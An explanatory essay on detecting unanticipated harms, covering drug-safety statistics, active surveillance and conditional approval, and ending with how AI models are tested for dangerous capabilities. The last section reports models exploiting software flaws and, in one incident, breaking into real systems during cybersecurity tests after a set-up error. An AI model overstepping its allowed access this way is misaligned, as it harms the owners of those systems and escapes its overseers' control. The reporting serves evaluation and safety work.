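The formula adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts to keep small counts from producing extreme ratios. Suppose the database contains one report of a drug with a very rare event, when 0.001 were expected. The raw ratio is 1,000, but it rests on a single report. Adding 0.5 to both numbers reduces it to 1.5/0.501, or about 3. With 1,000 reports where 250 were expected, the same addition barely changes the ratio of 4.

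This is a form of Bayesian shrinkage. The analyst starts by assuming that a drug and an event are probably unrelated, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, and the estimate can move away from 1 as reports accumulate. Adding 0.5 to each number gives the starting assumption the weight of half a report. *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011) recommends shrinkage to guard against false patterns when the expected count is low.

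Another method, the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker, derives its starting assumption from all the pairs in the database. The statistician William DuMouchel told the National Academies workshop that the method might reduce a ratio of 3,000 based on one report to 2 or 3. It changes a ratio based on 10 to 20 reports only slightly, and usually doesn't change one based on several hundred.

### Four reports and forty

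Suppose a company starts selling a new hay fever tablet. The database holds 200 reports about it, and four of them mention sudden hearing loss. Of the million reports about other drugs, 5,000 mention it. Sudden hearing loss therefore appears in 2% of the tablet's reports and 0.5% of the others, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. If the drug and the event were unrelated, we would expect about one of the tablet's reports to mention it.

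A few years later there are 2,000 reports about the tablet, and 40 mention hearing loss. For simplicity, suppose the reports about other drugs have not changed. The PRR is still 4, but it is now based on ten times as many cases.

Analysts allow for chance by using the lower end of a 95% interval instead of the estimate itself. For the ROR and the IC these lower limits are

ROR₀₂₅ = exp[ln ROR − 1.96√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

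IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3(*a* + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(*a* + 0.5)^(−3/2).

The PRR usually comes with a chi-squared value, which is larger when chance is a less plausible explanation for the difference:

χ² = *N*(*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

*Oritavancin safety*, a study of reports about an antibiotic, lists the usual thresholds, which appear in the last column:

| | 4 of 200 reports | 40 of 2,000 reports | Threshold |
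|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of the pair | 4 | 40 | at least 3 |
| PRR | 4.0 | 4.0 | at least 2 |
| χ² | 9.0 | 89.7 | at least 4 |
| ROR | 4.1 | 4.1 | |
| Lower limit of the ROR | 1.5 | 3.0 | above 1 |
| IC | 1.6 | 1.9 | |
| Lower limit of the IC | −0.2 | 1.4 | above 0 |

With 40 reports, the pair passes every test. With four, it passes the PRR and ROR tests but fails the IC test, because shrinkage and a wide margin of error pull the IC's lower limit below zero. An agency that relied on the PRR would start investigating at four reports. *Oritavancin safety* flags only pairs that pass all of these tests and another based on the gamma Poisson method, so it would not have flagged this pair at four reports.

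The stricter rule causes little delay here. If the next 50 reports about the tablet included one more case of hearing loss, making five in 250, the lower limit of the IC would rise to about 0.09 and the pair would meet the rule.

### A search without a hypothesis

Researchers can run this calculation without first suspecting that hay fever tablets damage hearing. A computer can fill in the same table for every drug and event in the database. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 7.7 million different drug-event pairs in the American data. This search covers every symptom that anyone has reported, not only the few outcomes that a clinical trial's protocol names in advance.

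The search works from a list, because each report must use terms from the medical dictionary. But the four databases that Panajotovikj and Mestres studied used 24,537 of those terms between them, and doctors already have names for most of the ways a body can go wrong. An unanticipated kind of drug harm is usually a new link between a drug and a condition that already has a name. For example, limb defects were in textbooks before thalidomide. A new illness would be harder to find, since some reporters might describe it as a rash, others as a fever and others as joint pain.

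The search also depends on people noticing possible harms. A fuzzer needs a programmed detector for each kind of failure, but a patient who goes deaf can wonder whether a new drug is the cause without being told to watch for deafness. The computer only has to count the suspicions people report.

In 2025 the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assessed reports of skin reactions around tattoos in people taking a group of cancer drugs. Trial designers would have had little reason to ask patients about tattoos. The committee recommended adding the reaction to the product information.

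Analysts can use the same method to look for harms that occur only when people combine drugs. They treat each pair of drugs in a report as if it were an additional drug, and calculate its ratios as usual. DuMouchel showed the National Academies workshop an example with the stomach drug cisapride and the antibiotic erythromycin. For a rare disturbance of the heart rhythm, the shrunken ratio was about 20 for each drug alone and nearly 230 for the two together.

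With so many comparisons, chance will produce some striking results. DuMouchel imagined a million pairs, each with an expected count of one in 100,000. About ten of them would have a report by chance, and each would look extraordinary to someone who had not considered the other 999,990. Shrinkage removes most of these flukes, but not errors caused by how people report.

### Why the ratios mislead

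The PRR depends on what else people report about the drug, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that the tablet makes hearing loss four times as likely. Suppose a drug doubled the risk of every adverse event, and people reported them all equally often. Every event would keep its usual share of the reports and every PRR would be about 1, so the method could miss a very dangerous drug.

Most harms go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospital studies. If the hay fever tablet's reactions went unreported at the overall median rate, its four reports would represent about 67 cases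 (4/0.06).

Even so, under-reporting does not necessarily distort the ratio. If people reported 6% of every kind of event for every drug, all four counts would shrink by the same proportion and the PRR would stay the same, but analysts would need longer to collect enough reports to reach a threshold. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem because it changes the ratio.

Reporting is very uneven. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, compared Yellow Cards from 1996 to 2000 with hospital records for 20 kinds of drug reaction. Depending on the reaction, the number of Yellow Cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of cases in hospital records. A figure above 100% means the hospital records were missing cases too. Reporting was generally better for fatal reactions.

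Publicity is one reason for the unevenness. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes three patterns:

- In the notoriety effect, news of a possible harm leads more people to report it.
- In the spillover effect, the attention spreads to similar drugs.
- In the Weber effect, reports rise soon after a drug goes on sale and later decline.

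If a newspaper linked the hay fever tablet to deafness, its PRR could double in a month even though the tablet was no more harmful than before. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Lawyers sent 2.5% of the American reports that identified the type of reporter. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that cancers of the digestive system had grown as a share of lawyers' reports since 2015, and suggested that lawsuits over stomach-acid drugs may be responsible.

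Duplicate reports can make one case look like several. If a patient takes drugs from three manufacturers, each company may report the same case. If all four of the tablet's early reports had concerned the same patient, there would have been only one case, too few to meet any of the usual thresholds. When Panajotovikj and Mestres removed apparent duplicates from the American database, it shrank from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. Their program looked for matching details, so it may have deleted some reports that weren't duplicates and missed some duplicates.

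A harmless drug can also appear to cause harm because of who takes it. If doctors often prescribe it with a harmful drug, it will appear in many of the same reports. The National Academies record calls this the innocent bystander effect. A drug for nausea will have many reports of nausea because its users were already sick. Childhood vaccines appear linked to sudden infant death unless analysts compare babies only with other babies, because vaccination and sudden infant death both occur at that age. Analysts can correct for age, sex and other drugs if the reports list them. Recognising that a symptom comes from the disease being treated usually takes medical judgement.

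### How one drug hides another

The comparison group in the table is every other drug in the database. If one of those drugs has many reports of the same event, it raises the expected count for all the others and can hide a real problem, an effect called masking.

Suppose only 16 (0.8%) of the hay fever tablet's 2,000 reports mention hearing loss. As before, 5,000 (0.5%) of the million other reports do. The PRR is 1.6, and the pair fails on the PRR, the ROR and the IC.

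Now suppose that 4,000 of those 5,000 reports concern one old antibiotic that doctors already know can cause deafness, and that the database holds 20,000 reports about it in all. Without the antibiotic, the comparison group has 980,000 reports, and 1,000 of them mention hearing loss:

PRR = (16/2,000) ÷ (1,000/980,000) ≈ 7.8.

The tablet now passes every threshold in the earlier table. Its own reports are the same as before, and only the comparison has changed.

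*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured this effect in the American data for osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. It used 34 control drugs with no known link to the condition. Without masking or other bias, their RORs would typically be about 1. The median was 0.16, so a drug that multiplied reports of the condition by five would still have seemed slightly protective. Drugs that slow bone loss and an HIV drug involved in lawsuits accounted for 58% of the cases. Removing the reports that named them as suspects raised the median to 0.38, and removing steroid drugs as well raised it to 0.44.

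Osteonecrosis is probably an extreme case of masking, because a few drugs account for most of its reports. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier research that found serious masking to be uncommon in large databases and to affect mainly events that people seldom report. This is somewhat reassuring for common events such as headaches, but rare events are also the ones that spontaneous reporting ought to detect best. Analysts can look for masking by removing the dominant drugs and repeating the calculation, as the osteonecrosis study did.

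### How many alarms are real

Researchers test these methods on known drug reactions. In *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, the ROR flagged between 60% and 87% of them, depending on the number of reports and how long the reactions took to appear. For reactions that took at least a week, it flagged 60% of those with at least five reports and 74% of those with at least 15. At least 93% of the drug-reaction pairs it flagged were real reactions. A method based on the timing of reactions found at most 34% of the known reactions, and where it did best, the ROR also found nearly all the same ones.

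That 93% doesn't apply to a search of a whole database, because it depends on what share of the tested pairs are real links. Suppose a method catches 60% of real links and wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs. If 800 of 1,000 pairs are real, it flags 480 of them and 20 false ones, so 96% of its flags are correct. If only 10 are real, it flags 6 of them and 99 false ones, so fewer than 6% of its flags are correct. Real, previously unknown harms are likely to be rare among the millions of pairs in a whole database.

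Panajotovikj and Mestres flagged every pair that had at least five reports and a lower limit for the PRR above 1. In the American data this produced 1.6 million flags, or 21% of all the pairs. One person working 1,600 hours a year would need about 1,000 years to review them at an hour each. Many of the flags would concern side effects already on the label, or symptoms of the disease being treated.

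Regulators therefore examine only a small selection in detail. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), which covers the agency's own database, reports that staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They closed 894 (74%), kept monitoring 99, and were still working on 175 at year's end. Only 33 (2.7%) went to the safety committee. Some of the closed signals may have been real, because reviewers can close a signal when the product information already covers the reaction. Nobody knows how many signals of new harms they closed by mistake.

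Few potential signals reach the committee, but those that do usually prove important enough to tell doctors and patients about. In 2025 the committee assessed 60 signals, including 27 from national regulators. It finished assessing 39 of the 60 and recommended new product information for 26 of those, or two-thirds.

Asking more people to search the same reports has not helped much. In a pilot that began in 2018, drug companies also monitored the European database for selected drugs. By the end of 2025 they had sent regulators 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal. The European Union has since ended the pilot.

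### Doctors and statistics

McBride identified thalidomide's harm without any statistical software. A sceptic could say that this is how people usually find serious drug harms, and that the formulas add little to an alert doctor's judgement.

The available figures do not settle the matter. *A stratification method based on clustering* cites Tau and colleagues' study of 228 FDA safety communications. The agency's reporting database was the original source for 87 (38%), and randomised trials for 81 (36%). This is good evidence that voluntary reports are useful, but a person reading the reports may have noticed the problem before any ratio passed a threshold. Of the potential signals that EMA staff reviewed in 2025, 68% came from screening the agency's database with the help of statistical tables, and 27% came from scientific articles. Staff closed most of the potential signals they reviewed.

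People who run these systems don't rely on the statistics alone. June Almenoff of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline told the National Academies workshop that the company used data mining to support its older methods, and that its medical staff checked every signal the data mining produced. She said the combined system saved safety reviewers 30% to 40% of their time.

The statistics are most useful when a harm is spread too thinly for any one doctor to recognise. Suppose the hay fever tablet causes sudden hearing loss in one user in 10,000. A doctor with 50 patients on the tablet has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a case, and a single case could easily be a coincidence. A million users would have about 100 cases. If 6% of those reached the database, there would be six reports, probably from six different doctors, which could be enough to pass the thresholds. But a case is reported only if the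 doctor or patient suspects the tablet, which is much less likely when the harm is a common disease, as it was with rofecoxib.

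## Active surveillance and conditional approval of drugs

In active surveillance, researchers look for drug harms in records such as insurance claims instead of waiting for doctors to report them. Doctors seldom report a heart attack as a drug reaction, but the patient's insurer receives bills for both the hospital treatment and any drugs the patient was taking. The records also show how many people took the drug, so researchers can calculate how often a harm occurs among its users.

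The main American system is Sentinel. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build it, and FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* dates the start of full-scale operation to 2016. Insurers and healthcare organisations keep their own patients' records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and each runs it and returns only summary results. The Sentinel Initiative reports that new data are currently being added for 138.7 million people.

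The European counterpart is DARWIN EU. According to EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making*, by February 2026 it drew on records of more than 250 million patients from 40 organisations in 18 countries. A typical study took 4.8 months from protocol approval to results.

Both systems do much besides look for harms. EMA ran 88 studies in the year to February 2026, most of them through DARWIN EU. Only 16 dealt with the safety of medicines, while 34 examined how people use medicines. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) counts 86 studies from 2022 to 2024. The system's work contributed to four changes to drug labels and one withdrawal. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act.

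Negative findings matter too. In 2019, a register of pregnancies suggested that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, might cause heart defects in babies. The register was small, so the FDA checked Sentinel's records and found no link.

### From 15 reports to a measured rate

In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. During its trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the label mentioned the possible risk and health officials watched for more cases.

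By July 1999, the US reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of the condition, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Roughly 51 in 100,000 infants normally develop the condition in a year, so about 15 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose (1.5 million × 7/365 × 0.00051). The vaccine could therefore have been harmless, or it could have been dangerous if most cases had gone unreported.

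The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Its researchers searched for infants with the obstruction in 19 states, whether or not anyone had blamed the vaccine, and compared 429 of them with 1,763 similar infants. The odds of an obstruction were about 22 times normal between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. The researchers estimated that the vaccine would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer had already withdrawn it in October 1999.

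Companies tested the next two rotavirus vaccines in trials of more than 60,000 infants each and found no increase in obstructions. Once millions of infants had received the vaccines, active surveillance detected a much smaller risk, of roughly one to five extra cases per 100,000. At that rate, the about 30,000 vaccinated infants in each trial would have had one or two extra cases at most. Regulators kept both vaccines in use because the vaccines prevent far more illness than they cause.

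### Comparing patients with themselves

The CDC researchers also compared the infants with themselves. Suppose that researchers follow vaccinated babies for 360 days each and treat the 12 days from day 3 to day 14 after the first dose as the risk period. If 10 obstructions occur in those 12 days and 29 in the other 348, the rate in the risk period is

(10/12) ÷ (29/348) = 10

times the rate at other times. For RotaShield, the figure was about 29.

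Because each baby is compared with itself, lasting differences between families, such as income or inherited illness, cannot explain the result. Researchers still have to correct for age, because intussusception is most common in the middle of the first year. The method suits sudden harms that follow a brief exposure, but it is of little use for a cancer that takes years to develop. It can also mislead if the harm affects later exposure, as when doctors cancel the second dose for a baby who has had an obstruction.

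### Checking the data every week

RotaShield was in use for almost a year before the CDC intervened. To catch such a problem sooner, researchers have to check the data repeatedly, and each check raises the risk of a false alarm. If a harmless drug has a 5% chance of failing one test, it has about a 19% chance of failing at least one of ten tests run as the data accumulate, and about a 32% chance with 50 tests.

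The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period by making each check harder to fail. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, researchers calculate a threshold in advance from the number of checks they plan and the amount of data they expect. At each check, they then measure how much better the data fit the extra risk they have observed than no extra risk. If they have seen *c* cases and expected *μ*, the log-likelihood ratio is

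LLR = *c* ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

when *c* is greater than *μ*, and 0 otherwise. They declare a signal as soon as it passes the threshold.

Suppose that sudden hearing loss normally affects 20 in 100,000 people a year, and that users of the hay fever tablet have taken it for a combined 20,000 years. The researchers expect four cases and find nine, which gives an LLR of 2.3. This would be significant in a single test, because chance would produce nine or more cases only about 2% of the time. But if the threshold for repeated checks is 3.3, the researchers keep watching. A month later they expect 4.5 cases and find 11. The LLR is now 3.33, so they declare a signal.

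*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how Brown and colleagues tested MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million people. The method detected the known harms of four of five drugs, including rofecoxib or drugs like it, and raised no alarm about two harmless drugs. But the researchers already knew which harm to look for in each case.

The threshold protects against chance but not against misleading records. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of weekly monitoring on whooping cough vaccines, in which the older type appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although trials had suggested the opposite. Recorded seizures had risen, probably because data collection had improved, which would have made the newer vaccine look worse. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the usual methods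 assume the data from earlier checks never change, although insurers may correct their records later. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* therefore recommends following rapid checks with a large, carefully designed study.

### Searching for harms nobody suspects

MaxSPRT can only monitor a harm that somebody has named, and much of Sentinel's safety work also starts with a named harm. In one case, a doctor noticed dangerously low blood sugar in an infant taking nadolol, one of a group of heart drugs called beta-blockers, and a report of it was published. The FDA used Sentinel to examine how often this happened in children, and combined the results with other evidence before adding a warning to the whole group of drugs.

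Researchers use tree-based scanning to search without such a lead. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes how they arrange diagnoses in a tree, with specific conditions as leaves and broader groups, such as all diseases of the digestive system, as branches. A computer then checks every leaf and branch for an excess of diagnoses among people taking the drug.

Searching the branches helps when doctors record the same harm under several diagnoses. Suppose the hay fever tablet damages the inner ear, and doctors record some cases as hearing loss, some as ringing in the ears and some as vertigo. If there are six cases of each where three were expected, each diagnosis has an LLR of only 1.2. The branch that contains all three has 18 cases where nine were expected, and an LLR of 3.5.

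To allow for flukes among the thousands of leaves and branches, the computer creates many random datasets in which the drug has no effect and records the most extreme result in each. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods* gives the formulas for this procedure. Researchers take a real result seriously only if it is more extreme than nearly all of the random ones.

The FDA tried the method on three drugs in 2022 and then began using it routinely, with five more widely used drugs. Most of the alerts matched side effects already known from trials, such as nausea with the diabetes drug semaglutide, or illnesses that the patients were likely to have anyway. The FDA investigated two alerts further and closed both after a preliminary review.

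These systems have therefore mostly tested suspicions people already had. Eight drugs are too few to show that tree-based scanning cannot find something new, and popular drugs that have been through large trials may have few harms left to find. The three pilots also excluded cancers and anything related to pregnancy, so they could not have found birth defects like those caused by thalidomide. And the method cannot detect a harm that never leads to a diagnosis.

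The 2007 law may still have helped the FDA act sooner. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports a study by Doernberg and colleagues of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Among the 91 drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 after the law. Across all the drugs, the time was an estimated 60% shorter, but the data were compatible with anything from 85% shorter to 7% longer. The result is uncertain, so "largely unchanged" is misleading. The law also gave the FDA power to order label changes, so Sentinel may account for little of any improvement.

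### Approval before the proof is complete

Regulators sometimes let a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces the American version, accelerated approval, to the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while trials continued. The company must show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and then run a confirmatory trial to check that the benefit exists.

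The lung cancer drug lurbinectedin shows what can go wrong with conditional approval. In June 2020, the FDA approved it for patients whose cancer had grown after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in the confirmatory trial of 724 people, patients who took the drug alone lived for a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those who received older chemotherapy. The drug caused fewer severe side effects. The FDA withdrew its approval for this use on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it.

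Like code coverage, a surrogate endpoint is easier to measure than the outcome people care about, and it can improve when that outcome does not. It also does not show whether a drug causes harm. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute bevacizumab's failure to extend the lives of breast cancer patients partly to deaths caused by the treatment.

The European Union grants conditional marketing authorisation on similar grounds. Each authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply for renewal and report on the required studies it has not yet completed. In the United States, an accelerated approval stays in force until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

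### Writing down what nobody has tested

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the European Union must submit a risk management plan with three lists:

- **Important identified risks** are harms that the evidence links to the medicine.
- **Important potential risks** are harms that the company has some reason to suspect.
- **Missing information** covers gaps in what anyone knows about the medicine's safety, often because trials excluded certain patients.

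The company also has to explain how it will study these risks and gaps and protect patients in the meantime. The first plan for Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, in December 2020, listed severe allergic reactions as an identified risk. It listed use in pregnancy, use in people with weakened immune systems, and long-term safety as missing information.

The third list stops a company from treating a lack of data as evidence of safety. If Chemie Grünenthal had needed such a plan in 1957, it would have had to state that nobody had studied thalidomide in pregnancy. Doctors would have seen the gap, and regulators could have asked how the company meant to fill it, whereas Frances Kelsey had to raise the question of pregnancy herself.

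But people can list only the gaps they recognise. The vaccine's first plan did not include heart inflammation in any of its lists, and regulators added it as an identified risk in 2021, after doctors reported cases. The list of missing information works best for untested groups of patients and untested lengths of treatment, because researchers can describe these gaps without knowing what harm they might find.

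### Do risk plans change what doctors do?

For some drugs, the FDA requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of precautions beyond those on the label. Thalidomide is now sold in the United States to treat a complication of leprosy and a blood cancer. Under its REMS, only certified doctors may prescribe it, and women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

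There is little evidence that such programmes work. In 2013, the inspector general of the US health department found that the FDA considered only 7 of 49 REMS to be meeting all their goals. One programme was meant to restrict fast-acting fentanyl products to patients already tolerant to opioids, because the drugs could kill anyone else. Five years after it began, at least a third of the patients who received them were not opioid-tolerant. Only one of the 19 studies that EMA ran for its safety committee in the year to February 2026 evaluated the effect of such precautions.

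Surveillance can also show that a precaution is unnecessary. Alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome, can cut off part of the bowel's blood supply. In 2016 the FDA made special training optional for alosetron's prescribers and stopped requiring them to put a sticker on each prescription. Sentinel's records from 2016 to 2020 showed that the complication was no more common than the label stated, and the FDA later ended the drug's safety programme. This evidence suggests that the abandoned precautions had been doing little, but it is only moderately strong because Sentinel did not compare similar patients with and without them.

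### Late trials and slow withdrawals

Confirmatory trials are often late. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study*, reports that Deshmukh and colleagues looked at accelerated approvals from 2012 to mid-2021 and found that more than half of the required trials missed their deadline, with few consequences for companies. In January 2026, Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue requirements. The median delay was only 4.6 months, but seven were more than a year late, one of them by almost five years.

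Safety studies can fall behind too. The FDA approved avacopan, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer study its safety further. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that the study had enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients by the autumn of 2025, when the drug had been on sale for four years. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the harms the study was supposed to examine. The agency wants the drug off the market, but Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies* reports that Amgen, which sells it, has refused to withdraw it.

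RAPS describes a study with more encouraging figures. By the end of 2023, companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. Some of those trials may still have been late, so this does not contradict the finding about deadlines.

Even a failed confirmatory trial may not end a drug's sales quickly. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, after a trial with 463 women. Results from the confirmatory trial, which enrolled 1,708 women, came out in 2019 and showed almost no difference: 11.0% of the women who received the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who received a placebo. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

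In late 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year. An early start helps because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawals. The first company to contest a withdrawal under it lost its approval after seven months, compared with 30 months for Makena. That is a single case, but the FDA was already becoming stricter. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, it withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer uses from 1999 to 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since.

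### Early access against delayed proof

Supporters of accelerated approval can point to large benefits. It gave patients earlier access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. That is an average of about three and a half months each, though some patients gained years and others nothing. Patients who will die within a year can't benefit from a drug that becomes available only after a three-year trial, however good the evidence from that trial is.

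Critics reply that many of these drugs do not help. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports that fewer than half of the cancer drugs in one study had shown a clinical benefit within five years. Patients who take an ineffective drug suffer its side effects and may miss a better treatment, as probably happened to some people with lung cancer who took lurbinectedin. Companies can charge full price while the confirmatory trial continues, so the maker of a drug that may not work has little reason to finish the trial quickly. The most beneficial cancer drugs tend to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, so a long delay is a reason for caution.

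The argument for early access is much stronger when a drug has a large effect on the surrogate endpoint. People with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. FDA staff thought that a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. But in 2016 the agency approved eteplirsen, which had produced less than 1% of the normal level. Its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirming the benefit and still sells the drug. In November 2025 the company published trials of two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, treated patients climbed stairs no better than those on a placebo. Sarepta plans to seek full approval for both drugs.

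## How AI models are assessed for dangerous capabilities

Assessors of AI models usually start from a particular harm and work back to a test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington research centre, calls a capability dangerous when it substantially weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model's ability to explain how to enrich uranium makes little difference to someone who has no uranium or centrifuges.

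### From a harm to a decision

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure in four steps, which are easier to follow as six:

1. Assessors name a harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers.
2. They trace the path to it in a threat model, which covers what the likely attackers can already do and where they would get stuck.
3. They design proxy tasks, safe substitutes that need the same skills. For the hospital attack, they might build a practice network for the model to break into.
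4. They elicit the model's best performance on these tasks.
5. They compare the results with a threshold, ideally one they chose beforehand.
6. If the model is over the threshold, the developer acts, for example by delaying its release, limiting who can use it, or pausing its training.

Elicitation means getting a model to do as well as it can. A model may fail a task because of a badly worded request, a missing tool, too few attempts, or safety training that makes it refuse. Assessors try to remove each obstacle and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks.

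Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages, can greatly change a test's result. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

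The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat. To assess whether criminals could misuse a model, assessors have to elicit at least as much capability as the criminals could. If the concern is that the model itself will act against people's wishes, they need to find everything it can do, because it might use abilities that no human managed to elicit.

### A cybersecurity example

Suppose a developer's threat model for the hospital attack describes a criminal gang that knows how to choose victims and collect ransoms, but can't turn a flaw in up-to-date software into control of a computer. The proxy task should measure how much an AI model helps with that step.

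Carlini and colleagues run a test of roughly this kind on Anthropic's models. They grade the worst failure a model can cause in each of about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, using a five-tier scale that runs from a simple crash to complete control of the program. With one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third tier once and went no higher. Claude Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier on ten fully updated programs.

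If the developer had made the fifth tier its threshold, Mythos Preview would have crossed it but the two older models would not. An average score would have hidden the danger, because ten successes in 7,000 is only 0.14%, and a gang may need only one success. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, to give defenders time before similar models became widely available.

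The test still covers only one step on the path to the harm. The gang would also have to reach the hospital's network and avoid its defenders, so somebody has to judge how much a model that reaches the fifth tier would help the gang cause the harm.

### What a threat model is good for

The best argument for this method is that it connects a test result to a decision. Without a threat model, a developer can see a worrying score and then decide that it doesn't matter. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can prove safety, but value them as shared reference points for debates about regulation.

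A threat model also helps people interpret results that seem to conflict. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the several stages of the work. A threat model that treats planning and laboratory work as separate steps lets an assessor see that the models' help with planning did not yet extend to the laboratory, and that later models need testing there too.

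Fixed tasks also let assessors compare models. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times.

Assessors cannot afford good tests for every harm they can imagine, so they have to choose. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark of 50 would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

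A threshold is less helpful when people can't agree whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, but said it was less confident in that judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, later examined the question with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

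### Looking without a list of harms

In open-ended assessment, people examine a model to find out what it can or will do, without working from a fixed list of harms. Experts may probe the model and follow up whatever surprises them, much as exploratory testers do. METR also sets models broad challenges. A June 2026 progress report from METR mentions eight, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

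Assessors can also read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

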